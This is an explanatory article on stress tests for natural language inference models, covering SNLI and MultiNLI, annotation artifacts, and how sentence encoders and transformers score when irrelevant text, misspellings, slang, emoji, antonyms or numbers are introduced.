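# Stress tests and diagnostic suites for natural language inference models

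## The entailment task and how models were scored

In natural language inference (NLI), a system is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It takes the premise as true and decides whether the hypothesis follows from it, contradicts it, or does neither. Older work calls this task recognizing textual entailment (RTE). Researchers have used it mostly to test how well systems understand language, and by 2017 neural networks were scoring about as well as people on its best-known benchmark. In 2018 several teams built test sets aimed at single abilities, such as recognizing antonyms or comparing numbers. The same kinds of network did much worse on these, sometimes worse than guessing.

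The three labels are easiest to see with one premise, "Two dogs are running through a field":

- **Entailment** (the hypothesis is true if the premise is): "There are animals outdoors."
- **Neutral** (it might be true): "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- **Contradiction** (it is false if the premise is true): "The pets are sitting on a couch."

The task allows everyday knowledge as well as strict logic. For example, a reader needs to know that dogs are animals and that fields are outdoors.

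Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) argue in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* for measuring understanding with NLI rather than with tasks such as translation or question answering, which mix understanding with other hard engineering problems. An NLI system only has to output one of three labels, so when it fails, the cause is probably a failure to represent meaning.

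### SNLI and MultiNLI

The RTE datasets of the 2000s were carefully labelled but had fewer than a thousand examples each, too few to train a neural network. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced a dataset large enough to train one, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 sentence pairs. Nearly all its premises are photo captions from Flickr30k, an existing collection. About 2,500 paid online workers (crowdworkers) saw a caption without the photo and wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The dog examples above come from the instructions given to these workers.

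So a pair's first label was the one its writer had been asked to write for. For about a tenth of the pairs, including the whole test set, four more workers labelled the pair afresh, and any label with at least three of the five votes became the "gold" label. A label got at least three votes for 98% of these pairs, and all five workers agreed on 58%.

Bowman and colleagues also had to decide whether to treat the two sentences in a pair as describing the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both are about the same boat, but the pair is neutral if they may be about different boats. If annotators never assume a shared event, almost nothing counts as a contradiction except pairs involving sweeping universal claims. But even unrelated sentences contradict each other if annotators always assume one, such as "I had a sandwich for lunch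 today" and a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg joining the Supreme Court. SNLI assumes a shared event and uses photo captions, where the assumption feels natural because two captions of one photo describe the same scene.

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) point out in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* that under SNLI's convention, "The president visited Alabama" contradicts "The president visited Mississippi", even though a president can visit both states. The older RTE datasets would call the pair neutral. A test that swaps one place or object for another relies on SNLI's convention for the answers it counts as correct, so a person or model that hasn't learned the convention will lose marks even if they understand every word.

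SNLI's captions were also its main limitation. Captions describe visible scenes, so they seldom contain words like "should" or "believe", and only 5% of SNLI's development pairs contain a negation. Williams and colleagues built the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI) to cover a wider range of language. The premises of its 433,000 pairs come from ten kinds of American English, including telephone calls, travel guides, government documents, fiction and the 9/11 Commission's report, and 31% of its development pairs contain a negation. The collection method was almost the same as SNLI's. A worker read a line of text and wrote one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation or event in it, one that might be correct, and one that was definitely incorrect. Individual workers' votes matched the gold label 88.7% of the time, compared with 89.0% for SNLI.

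Only five of MultiNLI's ten genres have training data, so its evaluation data is split into two halves. The *matched* half draws its premises from those five genres, and the *mismatched* half draws them from the other five. Most papers report both scores, which are usually within about a point of each other.

### Four families of model

**Sentence encoders** came first. An encoder of this kind turns each word into a list of numbers (a vector), runs a recurrent network over the sentence in both directions, and compresses the result into one vector of fixed length. It does this separately for the premise and the hypothesis. A small classifier then sees the two vectors $v_p$ and $v_h$, joined with their difference and their element-by-element product:

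$$m = [\,v_p,\; v_h,\; |v_p - v_h|,\; v_p \otimes v_h\,]$$

Nie and Bansal (2017) used this design in *Shortcut-Stacked Sentence Encoders for Multi-Domain Inference*. The model never directly compares a word of the premise with a word of the hypothesis. If the two sentences differ only in "kitchen" and "bathroom", the classifier can use that difference only if the encoder preserves it when compressing the sentences into $v_p$ and $v_h$.

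**Alignment models** remove this bottleneck with attention, a mechanism that lets each word of one sentence look for its counterparts in the other. In ESIM, the model that Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2016) presented in *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference*, every premise word $\bar a_i$ gets a similarity score with every hypothesis word $\bar b_j$, and the scores become the weights of an average:

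$$e_{ij} = \bar a_i^{T}\,\bar b_j, \qquad \tilde a_i = \sum_j \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}\;\bar b_j$$

The vector $\tilde a_i$ roughly represents the part of the hypothesis that corresponds to premise word $i$. ESIM compares it with $\bar a_i$, does the same in the other direction, and combines all these local comparisons into one prediction. A simpler related model, Decomposable Attention, aligns words without any information about their order (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016, *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*). It still set a record on SNLI, which suggests that doing well on the benchmark required little knowledge of word order.

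**Fine-tuned transformers** arrived in 2018. The best known is BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which is trained in two stages. In pre-training, the network learns mainly by predicting hidden words in about 3.3 billion words of text from books and Wikipedia. In fine-tuning, it trains on labelled NLI pairs. The premise and hypothesis are joined into one sequence with a separator between them, so attention runs across both sentences in every layer. Fine-tuning adds only a small output layer for the three labels. The main difference from the earlier families is that BERT learns most of its information about words before fine-tuning, while they started from ready-made word vectors and learned nearly everything else from SNLI or MultiNLI.

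**Prompted large language models** need no NLI training stage. The tester describes the task in plain words and reads the model's answer. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026), for example, prompted GPT-4o-mini to reply with exactly one word, "entailment, neutral, or contradiction", and no explanation. A prompt may also include a few solved examples. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) posed NLI as a multiple-choice question to six Llama and Mistral models. Scores were rather poor with no solved examples, improved markedly with one, and rose little beyond three or four. These were base models, not yet trained to follow instructions, so the poor scores without examples may be due as much to the answer format as to the inference.

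### The scores that made the task look nearly solved

In 2015 the best system in the SNLI paper, a classifier built on hand-designed features, reached 78.2% accuracy. *Natural Language Inference over Interaction Space* (Gong, Luo and Zhang, 2017) reported 88.0% for DIIN, an alignment model, and 88.9% for several copies of it voting together. Glockner and colleagues gave an estimate of 87.7% for human performance on the same test set.

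| Model | Family | SNLI | MultiNLI (matched / mismatched) | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut-stacked encoder | sentence encoder | 86.1% | 74.6 / 73.6% | Nie and Bansal |
| ESIM | alignment | 88.0% | 72.3 / 72.1% | Chen and colleagues; Williams and colleagues |
| DIIN | alignment | 88.0% | 78.8 / 77.8% | Gong and colleagues |
| OpenAI GPT | fine-tuned transformer | – | 82.1 / 81.4% | Devlin and colleagues |
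| BERT (large) | fine-tuned transformer | – | 86.7 / 85.9% | Devlin and colleagues |

"Nearly solved" was a fair description of SNLI by the end of 2017, but it was premature for MultiNLI until BERT appeared in October 2018. The models tested in 2018 therefore differed in how well they handled ordinary examples. The systems that Glockner and colleagues tested scored between 84.7% and 88.6% on SNLI. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) tested six sentence encoders that scored between 63.5% and 74.8% on MultiNLI's development data, so they were already getting at least a quarter of ordinary examples wrong.

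Later fine-tuned models, all successors of BERT, scored higher. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, list MultiNLI scores of 90.2% for RoBERTa, 91.1% for DeBERTa and 92.2% for T5. They add that developers of current language models seldom report NLI scores. There may be little left to measure on the standard sets. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the largest Llama 3.1 model's MultiNLI answers that had been marked wrong, and found some ambiguity about the right label in every case.

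### Annotation artifacts

People who write thousands of sentences to order fall into habits that reveal the label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It never saw a premise, so it could not have been doing inference, but it still labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI it reached 53.9% (matched) and 52.3% (mismatched). The paper calls the patterns that reveal the label annotation artifacts. Workers who needed a contradiction used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping. For a neutral sentence they added a reason or a purpose, which also made it longer. For an entailment they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". SNLI's own instructions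 included examples of both a general word and an added purpose, in the sample answers "animals outdoors" and a puppy running "to catch a stick". Hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on NLI data written by language models, according to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024).

Researchers usually score a model on held-out examples, which it never saw in training. Accuracy on held-out examples collected in the same way as the training data is called *in-distribution accuracy*, and every benchmark score above is of this kind or close to it. Held-out testing can detect a model that has merely memorized its training pairs, but not one that has learned to associate "nobody" with contradiction. The same pool of workers wrote the test hypotheses under the same instructions, so "nobody" still mostly goes with contradiction there. MultiNLI's mismatched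 half doesn't help much, because its premises come from different sources but its hypotheses were written in the same way. The hypothesis-only classifier scores less than two points lower on it.

To estimate how much models relied on these cues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. DIIN scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. On matched MultiNLI, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. These gaps are large, but they may overstate DIIN's reliance on the cues. The cues are absent or misleading in the hard examples, so even a model that used them only to break ties would do worse there. DIIN's 72.7% on hard SNLI examples is also far above chance, so it was using some information from the premise.

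### Challenge sets and the two meanings of "chance"

A *challenge set* is a test set built to isolate a particular ability or weakness, without trying to resemble the training data. The idea is older than neural NLI (the hand-built FraCaS suite dates from 1996). The best-known modern example is probably HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) used in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* to test whether models assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of words from the premise. Challenge sets give up representativeness to test a more specific question. In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) likewise say they do not expect scores on the expert-written diagnostic examples released with their benchmark to reflect overall performance.

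Giving up representativeness has a side effect on the arithmetic. When a paper says that a model did "worse than chance", chance can mean two different things. One is a random guess among three labels. If the shares of the labels in the test set are $p_E$, $p_N$ and $p_C$, a uniform random guesser expects to score

$$\tfrac13 p_E + \tfrac13 p_N + \tfrac13 p_C = \tfrac13,$$

which is 33% whatever the mix. The other is the *constant-answer baseline*, the score of a system that always gives the test set's most common label. That equals the largest of the three shares, so it depends entirely on the mix.

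Label balance was not a concern on SNLI and MultiNLI because each worker wrote one hypothesis per label. The labels are nearly equal in number, and a baseline that always gives the same answer scores between 34% and 37%. Challenge sets are often unbalanced because a rule that swaps words tends to produce examples with the same label. The antonym test of Naik and colleagues is the extreme case, since the intended label is always contradiction. Random guessing scores 33% on that test, while always answering "contradiction" scores 100%.

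Scores on a test set with unbalanced labels are easy to misread. Suppose 80% of the pairs are contradictions and a model scores 60%. That is well above the 33% expected from random guessing among three labels, but a model could reach it without any understanding by answering "contradiction" somewhat more often than the other labels. The score is also well below the 80% that a model would get by always answering "contradiction", but this doesn't prove ignorance, since a model trained on balanced data has had no chance to learn that this test favours one answer. Random guessing doesn't produce a score far below 33% on a reasonably large test, so a model that scores this low must be consistently choosing some wrong label, and it is useful to find out which one.

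## Tests that append irrelevant text or misspell a word

Naik and colleagues began with real mistakes. They took the shortcut-stacked model of Nie and Bansal, then the best sentence encoder on MultiNLI, sampled 100 pairs that it had labelled wrongly, and sorted them by what seemed to have gone wrong. (The published shares add up to 101%.)

| Apparent cause | Share | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
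| Word overlap | 29% | The model answers "entailment" because the sentences share many words, or "neutral" because they share few |
| Unexplained | 26% | No visible cause |
| Negation | 13% | A word like "no" or "not" triggers "contradiction" |
| Real-world knowledge | 12% | The answer depends on a fact that neither sentence states |
| Ambiguity | 6% | People are unsure of the answer too |
| Antonymy | 5% | The model misses a contradiction that rests on a pair of opposites |
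| Numbers | 4% | The answer depends on comparing numbers or quantities |
| Length mismatch | 3% | The premise is much longer than the hypothesis |
| Grammar and spelling | 3% | One of the sentences is badly formed |

These are educated guesses, because a wrong answer alone isn't enough to identify its cause. The largest category could also fit many mistakes, since it includes both pairs that share many words and pairs that share few. The stress tests check some of the guesses experimentally, by changing one feature of a pair without changing the correct label and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

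Four of the six tests alter pairs from MultiNLI's development sets and keep their labels. Three are "distraction" tests, which add irrelevant text, and the fourth is a "noise" test, which misspells a word. The labels stay nearly balanced, so random guessing and always giving the same answer both score between 33% and 37%. The next section covers the other two tests, on antonyms and numbers, which need new pairs with new labels.

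### Adding a statement that is always true

The distraction tests rest on a small piece of logic. Call the premise $p$ and the hypothesis $h$, and let $T$ be a tautology, a statement that is true in every possible situation. Joining $T$ to a sentence with "and" makes no difference to when the sentence is true:

$$p \wedge T \equiv p, \qquad h \wedge T \equiv h$$

So if $p$ entails $h$, it also entails $h \wedge T$. If $p$ rules out $h$, it also rules out $h \wedge T$, because the conjunction can't be true unless $h$ is. If $p$ leaves $h$ open, it leaves $h \wedge T$ open. The same holds when $T$ is added to the premise. Since all three labels stay correct, a program can alter every pair in the development sets and reuse the old labels without anyone reading the new pairs.

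Naik and colleagues used these strings:

- **Word overlap:** "and true is true", at the end of the hypothesis.
- **Negation:** "and false is not true", at the end of the hypothesis.
- **Length mismatch:** "and true is true" five times over, at the end of the premise.

Logic guarantees the labels, but nobody writes like this, and a puzzled reader might not choose the label that logic dictates. (A later section covers human checks of the labels.)

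The name of the word-overlap test is misleading, because the text it appends can lower the overlap between hypothesis and premise. *Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) defines overlap as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. One of its examples has the premise "A little kid in blue is sledding down a snowy hill" and the hypothesis "A little kid in blue sledding". All six words of the hypothesis are in the premise, so the overlap is 100%. Appending "and true is true" adds four words to the hypothesis, of which only "is" occurs in the premise, so the overlap falls to 7/10, or 70%.

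More generally, suppose $k$ of the hypothesis's $n$ words occur in the premise, and $c$ of the four added words do. The overlap changes from

$$\frac{k}{n} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{k+c}{n+4},$$

which is a decrease whenever $k/n$ is larger than $c/4$. Few premises contain "true", so $c$ is usually 0, 1 or 2. The overlap can go up if the two sentences had almost nothing in common to begin with, but in most pairs it goes down. The test therefore targets only half of the "word overlap" category in the error analysis, the half where sentences share few words and the model answers "neutral".

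### How six sentence encoders scored

All six models that Naik and colleagues tested compress each sentence into a single vector before comparing the two. Three came from a 2017 competition for such encoders, which Nangia, Williams and colleagues (2017) describe in *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*. Nie and Bansal built one of the three. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2017) presented another in *Recurrent Neural Network-Based Sentence Encoder with Gated Attention for Natural Language Inference*. It is related to ESIM but has no attention between sentences. Balazs, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2017) presented the third in *Refining Raw Sentence Representations for Textual Entailment Recognition via Attention*.

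The other three were InferSent, a general-purpose encoder that Facebook researchers released in 2017, and two simple baselines from the MultiNLI paper. The baselines are a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), which is a standard recurrent network, and a bag-of-words model, which adds up the vectors of a sentence's words and ignores their order.

| Model | Unaltered | Word overlap | Negation | Length mismatch | Misspelling |
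|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal | 74.2% | 47.2% | 39.5% | 48.2% | 51.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | 73.7% | 58.3% | 52.4% | 63.7% | 68.3% |
| Balazs and colleagues | 71.3% | 53.7% | 49.5% | 48.6% | 66.6% |
| InferSent | 70.3% | 50.0% | 46.8% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
| BiLSTM baseline | 70.2% | 57.0% | 51.4% | 49.7% | 65.0% |
| Bag-of-words baseline | 63.5% | 53.6% | 43.7% | 48.0% | 60.3% |

These are accuracies on the matched half of the data. The mismatched scores are within two points of them.

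Every model lost between 3 and 35 points of accuracy on every test. None did worse than guessing, although Nie and Bansal's model came close on the negation test.

That model has the best score on unaltered pairs but the worst on three of the four tests, and on length mismatch it is only 0.2 points above the worst. Part of this may be a selection effect, since Naik and colleagues designed the tests around only this model's mistakes. But selection can hardly explain the misspelling result. Badly formed sentences accounted for just 3% of the model's mistakes in the error analysis, but misspellings lowered its score by 23 points, almost twice the largest drop for any other model.

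The 3% and the 23 points are consistent because they measure different things. The error analysis estimates the share of mistakes a weakness causes on ordinary MultiNLI text, where misspellings are rare. The stress test measures how much performance drops when every pair triggers the weakness. Length mismatch similarly accounts for only 3% of the mistakes but causes a 26-point drop.

### Why the models answered "neutral"

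Naik and colleagues found that models mislabeled entailments and contradictions as "neutral" more often on the distraction tests. A likely reason is that crowdworkers tended to make their neutral sentences longer, with details that weren't in the premise. A hypothesis ending in "and true is true" is also longer than usual, and its last few words match little or nothing in the premise. A model that has learned to treat unmatched words as a sign of "neutral" will give that answer whatever the words mean.

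Rajaee and colleagues measured how word overlap affects accuracy on natural pairs. They fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI and grouped all SNLI pairs by overlap. BERT recognized 99.7% of the entailments with full overlap, 85.2% of those with an overlap between 60% and 80%, and 55.5% of those with an overlap above zero but below 20%. On neutral and contradiction pairs combined, accuracy rose as overlap fell, from 13.3% at full overlap to 96.7% in the same low-overlap group. RoBERTa showed the same pattern, but its accuracy on entailments dropped less.

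This evidence alone has another possible explanation, because entailments with little overlap are often harder inferences. In one example, the model has to recognize that young people playing poker at a table are "gathered around a flat surface to play a card game". BERT might fail on such pairs because it fails to recognize the paraphrase. The stress test avoids this problem, since each altered pair needs exactly the same inference as the original, but its added text is bizarre. The two kinds of evidence have different flaws and both support the overlap explanation, which makes it fairly convincing.

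Rajaee and colleagues also tested where the overlap bias comes from. They took BERT before any NLI training and had it fill in "yes", "maybe" or "no" between the two sentences of pairs from HANS, where every word of the hypothesis is in the premise. It got 57.5% of the entailments and 53.1% of the other pairs right, so it hardly favoured either answer. After fine-tuning on 32 examples, it got 98.3% of the entailments right but only 3.3% of the other pairs. They conclude that the bias comes from fine-tuning, not pre-training. That is plausible, but before fine-tuning the model was close to guessing, so it had little consistent behaviour of any kind. HANS also covers only full overlap, so the experiment doesn't directly test the origin of the opposite bias, which is to predict "not entailed" when the sentences share few words.

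**The negation test** didn't produce the expected surge in false contradictions. Naik and colleagues had built it to provoke them because "no" and "not" seemed to cause that mistake in the error analysis, but false neutrals rose here too. The likely reason is that "and false is not true" adds unmatched words as well as a negation. The negation pulls the model towards "contradiction", but most of the phrase's five words, one more than in the word-overlap test, match nothing in the premise. This pulls the model towards "neutral", and that effect seems to have been stronger.

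The word-overlap test is a rough control for the negation test, because its phrase is almost the same but contains no negation. Nie and Bansal's model lost 27.0 points with "and true is true" and 34.7 points with "and false is not true", so most of the loss came from having extra text at all. In five of the six models, the phrase without a negation produced at least 70% of the loss on the negation test, and in the bag-of-words model it produced half. Negation wasn't unusually hard in ordinary pairs either. Nangia and colleagues tagged a sample of the development data by linguistic feature, and the single models of Chen's and Balazs's teams both got 75% of the matched pairs with negation right, slightly more than their overall scores.

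The length-mismatch test needs a different explanation. The hypothesis doesn't change, and the premise keeps every word they shared, so the overlap can't fall. The added text probably dilutes the premise. MultiNLI's premises average 22 words, and the test adds 20 more. An encoder must combine its word-by-word outputs into one vector, a step called pooling. With average pooling, nearly half of the premise's vector now comes from the added tautology. Max pooling keeps the largest value found anywhere in the sentence for each position in the vector, so a few informative words can still stand out.

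The scores only partly fit this explanation. The three models that average or add up their words lost between 15 and 23 points. InferSent, which uses max pooling, lost 12, and Chen's model, which uses both methods, lost 10. But Nie and Bansal's model, which also uses max pooling, lost 26.

### Misspelled words

The noise test misspells a word either by swapping two neighbouring letters, as in "teh" for "the", or by replacing a letter with one next to it on an English keyboard, as in "contractimg" for "contracting".

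Most of the six models look up each word in a fixed list of vectors. A misspelled word often isn't on the list, so the model uses a random or generic vector that doesn't carry the word's meaning. How much this lowers accuracy depends on whether the model has another way to recognize the word and on how much one bad vector affects its representation of the rest of the sentence.

Chen and colleagues' model builds part of each word's vector from its letters, using a small network that processes them in groups of one, three and five. "Contractimg" shares ten of its eleven letters with "contracting", so much of this part of the vector is preserved. The model lost only 5.4 points.

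Average pooling limits the damage from one bad word vector, which makes up only a twentieth of the average in a twenty-word sentence. The best version of Balazs and colleagues' model, which uses average pooling but no information about letters, lost 4.7 points. The BiLSTM baseline, which also averages, lost 5.2, and the bag-of-words baseline lost 3.2. Max pooling lacks this protection, because a single odd vector can supply the largest value at many positions. The two models that rely on max pooling alone lost the most, with InferSent losing 12.0 points and Nie and Bansal's model losing 23.1. Pooling may not explain these differences, because the models differ in many other ways and nobody varied the pooling while holding everything else fixed.

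Developers can learn almost nothing about this from ordinary benchmark scores. When Chen and colleagues removed the letter-reading network, their matched accuracy fell from 73.5% to 72.9% and their mismatched accuracy from 73.6% to 73.5%. Balazs and colleagues trained each version of their model ten times. With average pooling, they got 71.3% both with and without letters. Max pooling gave 71.0% with letters and 70.6% without, differences too small to distinguish from chance. Another team in the competition gained over 2.5 points by switching from average to max pooling, according to Nangia and colleagues. So a developer who looked only at MultiNLI accuracy had little reason to add letter-level input and some reason to choose max pooling, which seems to cope worse with typos.

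More recent models handle typos better on this task. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, prompted 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families with three solved examples each. Their typos imitate real typing more closely than the 2018 ones. For example, longer words get more errors, the first letter of a word is never changed, and two letters are swapped only if a typist would type them with different hands. They tested NLI on XNLI, a multilingual dataset in the style of MultiNLI.

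With one typo for every ten words, the Qwen models' average NLI accuracy hardly changed. The 2018 test had a lower rate, less than 5%, because it misspelled one word in a pair with a 22-word premise. Much higher rates clearly reduced accuracy. One Gemma model, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi, scored 55.8% with one typo per ten words, 49.3% with four and 43.2% with seven. The last figure isn't far above guessing, but people would also struggle with such text. Typos harmed performance less on NLI than on the other tasks in the study, especially mathematical reasoning, perhaps because a model can often pick one of three labels correctly without reading every word.

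### Slang, emoji and filler words

An April 2026 study, *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, applies the idea to informal online writing. In SNLI and MultiNLI pairs, it replaces formal words with slang ("friend" becomes "homie"), replaces common nouns and verbs with emoji, or adds a filler such as "deadass", "tbh" or "no cap" to the end of the hypothesis. A fourth version combines all three changes. Adding a filler is similar to adding "and true is true", since neither should affect the label.

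| Model and dataset | Unaltered | Slang | Emoji | Filler | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small, SNLI | 89.1% | 88.0% | 80.9% | 80.2% | 75.9% |
| RoBERTa-large, SNLI | 93.1% | 92.8% | 85.1% | 89.8% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, SNLI | 87.9% | 87.3% | 83.0% | 86.3% | 81.6% |
| ELECTRA-small, MultiNLI | 81.5% | 80.8% | 81.0% | 75.5% | 76.1% |
| RoBERTa-large, MultiNLI | 90.6% | 90.1% | 89.8% | 87.6% | 88.0% |
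| GPT-4o-mini, MultiNLI | 82.6% | 82.6% | 82.4% | 81.9% | 81.5% |

ELECTRA-small and RoBERTa-large are fine-tuned transformers with 14 million and 355 million parameters. On SNLI, emoji lower ELECTRA's score by 8 points and fillers lower it by 9. According to the study, these similar drops have different causes.

It attributes the emoji losses to *tokenization failure*. A tokenizer splits text into pieces from a fixed list before a transformer processes it. ELECTRA's list has about 30,000 pieces and no emoji, so the tokenizer replaces each emoji with a marker that means "unknown". After the emoji substitution, 93.6% of the SNLI pairs contained at least one marker, and the average was 2.9 per pair. The information is lost before the text reaches the model, much as it was with misspelled words in the 2018 encoders.

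The study attributes the filler losses to *distribution shift*, a difference between the test text and the training text. The tokenizer handles every filler without using the "unknown" marker, but fillers never occur in SNLI or MultiNLI, so the model has had no chance to learn that they don't matter.

If this is right, the two problems should need different remedies. Turning emoji back into words before tokenization raised ELECTRA's SNLI accuracy from 80.9% to 88.7%, while training on altered examples reached only 84.7%. Training worked better for fillers, reaching 89.4%, compared with 82.4% for a filter that removes them. Using both remedies together gave 88.9% even on the version with all three changes.

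RoBERTa's results strengthen the emoji half of this argument, which was already strong. RoBERTa's tokenizer can represent any character, so it never discards an emoji, though it breaks emoji into fragments. The model still lost 8 points, but training it on altered examples worked as well as turning emoji back into words (both gave 92.7%). That makes sense if training can teach a model about emoji only when its tokenizer keeps them. It also suggests that RoBERTa's trouble with emoji was mostly due to distribution shift.

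The filter supposedly catches every filler, so it should restore the original sentences and bring ELECTRA back to about 89% accuracy, but accuracy rose by only two points. Something must have remained in the text or changed, and the paper doesn't explain what. The better evidence for distribution shift is that the tokenizer loses nothing and that training on altered examples removes the problem.

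The wrong answers also differ from those in the 2018 tests, where text at the end of the hypothesis mainly produced false neutrals. SNLI has nearly equal numbers of each label, so one can calculate from the study's error rates how often ELECTRA gave each answer. With fillers, it answered "contradiction" about 124 times for every 100 true contradictions, and "neutral" slightly less often than it should have. Low overlap therefore can't fully explain the errors, and the particular words seem to matter. "No cap" contains "no", which is associated with contradiction in SNLI, but the published results pool all nine fillers, so they can't show whether such words cause the errors.

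Replacing words with emoji made almost no difference to accuracy on MultiNLI, which the study attributes to the dataset's wider range of genres. A simpler possible explanation is that the emoji list, which has entries like "man" and "running", suits photo captions, so fewer words changed in MultiNLI's reports and telephone calls. The study altered every word it could, which is more than most people do, and describes its accuracy drops as a probable upper bound.

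### The tests in Spanish

Rodríguez, Perez and Manrique (2025), in *ESNLIR*, rebuilt four of the tests for a new Spanish dataset. For word overlap they added "y verdadero es verdadero" ("and true is true") to the hypothesis, and for negation "y falso no es verdadero" ("and false is not true"). For length mismatch they repeated "y verdadero es verdadero" at the end of the premise, and for the fourth test they misspelled a word in the premise. They describe the word-overlap test as creating a mismatch between the words of the two sentences, a more accurate description than its name.

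Their dataset is quite unlike SNLI and MultiNLI. A program collected the pairs from Spanish books, news, theses and other texts, and labelled neighbouring sentences by the phrase that links them. "Sin embargo" ("however") signals a contrast, "es decir" ("that is") signals an entailment, and "por lo tanto" ("therefore") signals "reasoning", a fourth label for pairs whose premise gives a cause or reason for the hypothesis. Neutral pairs combine sentences from different paragraphs. The four labels are balanced, so random guessing scores 25%. The table gives the accuracy of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual transformer, on each label.

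| Test | Contrasting | Entailment | Neutral | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 66.4% | 67.6% | 69.5% | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| Word overlap | 62.4% | 63.7% | 71.9% | 66.5% | 66.1% |
| Negation | 58.0% | 57.5% | 74.4% | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Length mismatch | 51.3% | 52.4% | 75.5% | 65.4% | 61.2% |
| Misspelling | 68.7% | 64.6% | 67.7% | 65.9% | 66.7% |

All three distraction tests made the model better at neutral pairs and worse at contrasts and entailments. This is consistent with the added text pushing the model towards "neutral", as in English. The negation phrase again failed to push it towards "contrast", the label nearest to contradiction. The dataset's construction probably encourages this shift towards "neutral", because sentences from different paragraphs tend to share fewer words than neighbouring ones, and a model can learn to use that difference.

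The average losses, between 1 and 7 points, are much smaller than those of 2018. XLM-RoBERTa is a stronger kind of model, but the language, the labels and the data also changed, so it is unclear which of these reduced the losses. The labels are also noisy. When 27 students labelled 2,000 of the pairs, the majority label matched the automatic one on only 974. This makes the absolute scores hard to interpret but matters less for the changes between rows, since each test uses the same pairs and labels.

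Misspelling a word in the premise lowered accuracy by less than one point on average, and accuracy on contrasts rose slightly. XLM-RoBERTa's tokenizer breaks an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces, so a typo usually leaves part of the word intact.

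## Tests of antonyms and numbers generated by rule

Naik and colleagues wrote rules that generate new pairs and their labels for the last two stress tests, on antonyms and numbers. They call these "competence" tests because a model needs some knowledge of opposites or quantities to pass them.

### Making contradictions out of antonyms

A program goes through the premises and hypotheses of MultiNLI's development sets one sentence at a time:

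1. It picks an adjective or noun, such as "light" in "She carried a light suitcase".
2. It decides which sense the word has there, using the Lesk algorithm, a method from 1986. Lesk compares the dictionary definition of each sense with the surrounding words and chooses the sense that has the most words in common with them.
3. It looks up an antonym of that sense in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The right choice here is "heavy", but a wrong guess about the sense could give "dark".
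4. It swaps in the antonym, pairs the original sentence with the new one, and labels the pair a contradiction.

This produced 1,561 pairs from the matched half and 1,734 from the mismatched half. One of them is "I love the Cinderella story" with "I hate the Cinderella story". The rules should have excluded it, because they cover only adjectives and nouns and "love" is a verb here. The program probably mistook it for a noun. The label is still right, but other slips produce pairs that aren't contradictions. A later section covers how often this happens.

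| Model | Antonyms, matched | Antonyms, mismatched | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal | 15.1% | 19.3% | 21.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | 11.6% | 9.3% | 30.3% |
| Balazs and colleagues | 36.4% | 32.8% | 30.2% |
| InferSent | 14.4% | 10.2% | 28.8% |
| BiLSTM baseline | 13.2% | 9.8% | 31.3% |
| Bag-of-words baseline | 6.3% | 3.6% | 30.3% |
| Random guess | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Always the most common label | 100% | 100% | 33% |

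### Why the antonym scores are so far below chance

Five of the six models score below 20% on antonyms. Bad luck can't explain that. A random guesser's score on 1,561 pairs has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac23}{1561}} \approx 1.2 \text{ percentage points},$$

so the bag-of-words model's 6.3% is more than 20 standard deviations below 33%.

The two Cinderella sentences share four words in the same order and differ only in "love" and "hate". A model that has not learned the antonyms in this test, and has the usual bias towards "entailment" for overlapping sentences, will fail almost every item. Without the bias, it would score near 33%, so a score of 6% requires both problems.

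The wrong answers fit this explanation. Across the four published models, false entailments made up an average of 86.4% of the errors on the matched half and 87.6% on the mismatched half. The averages hide a wide range, from 67% to 99.8%. Combining these shares with the accuracies shows how often each model gave each answer on the matched half:

| Model | "Entailment" | "Neutral" | "Contradiction" (correct) |
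|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 88% | 0.2% | 12% |
| InferSent | 85% | 0.5% | 14% |
| Nie and Bansal | 68% | 17% | 15% |
| Balazs and colleagues | 42% | 21% | 36% |

The antonym test keeps word overlap almost complete, so it covers the half of the "word overlap" category that the word-overlap test missed. The bag-of-words model is insensitive to a single changed word, which protected it from misspellings and probably also explains why it does worst on antonyms.

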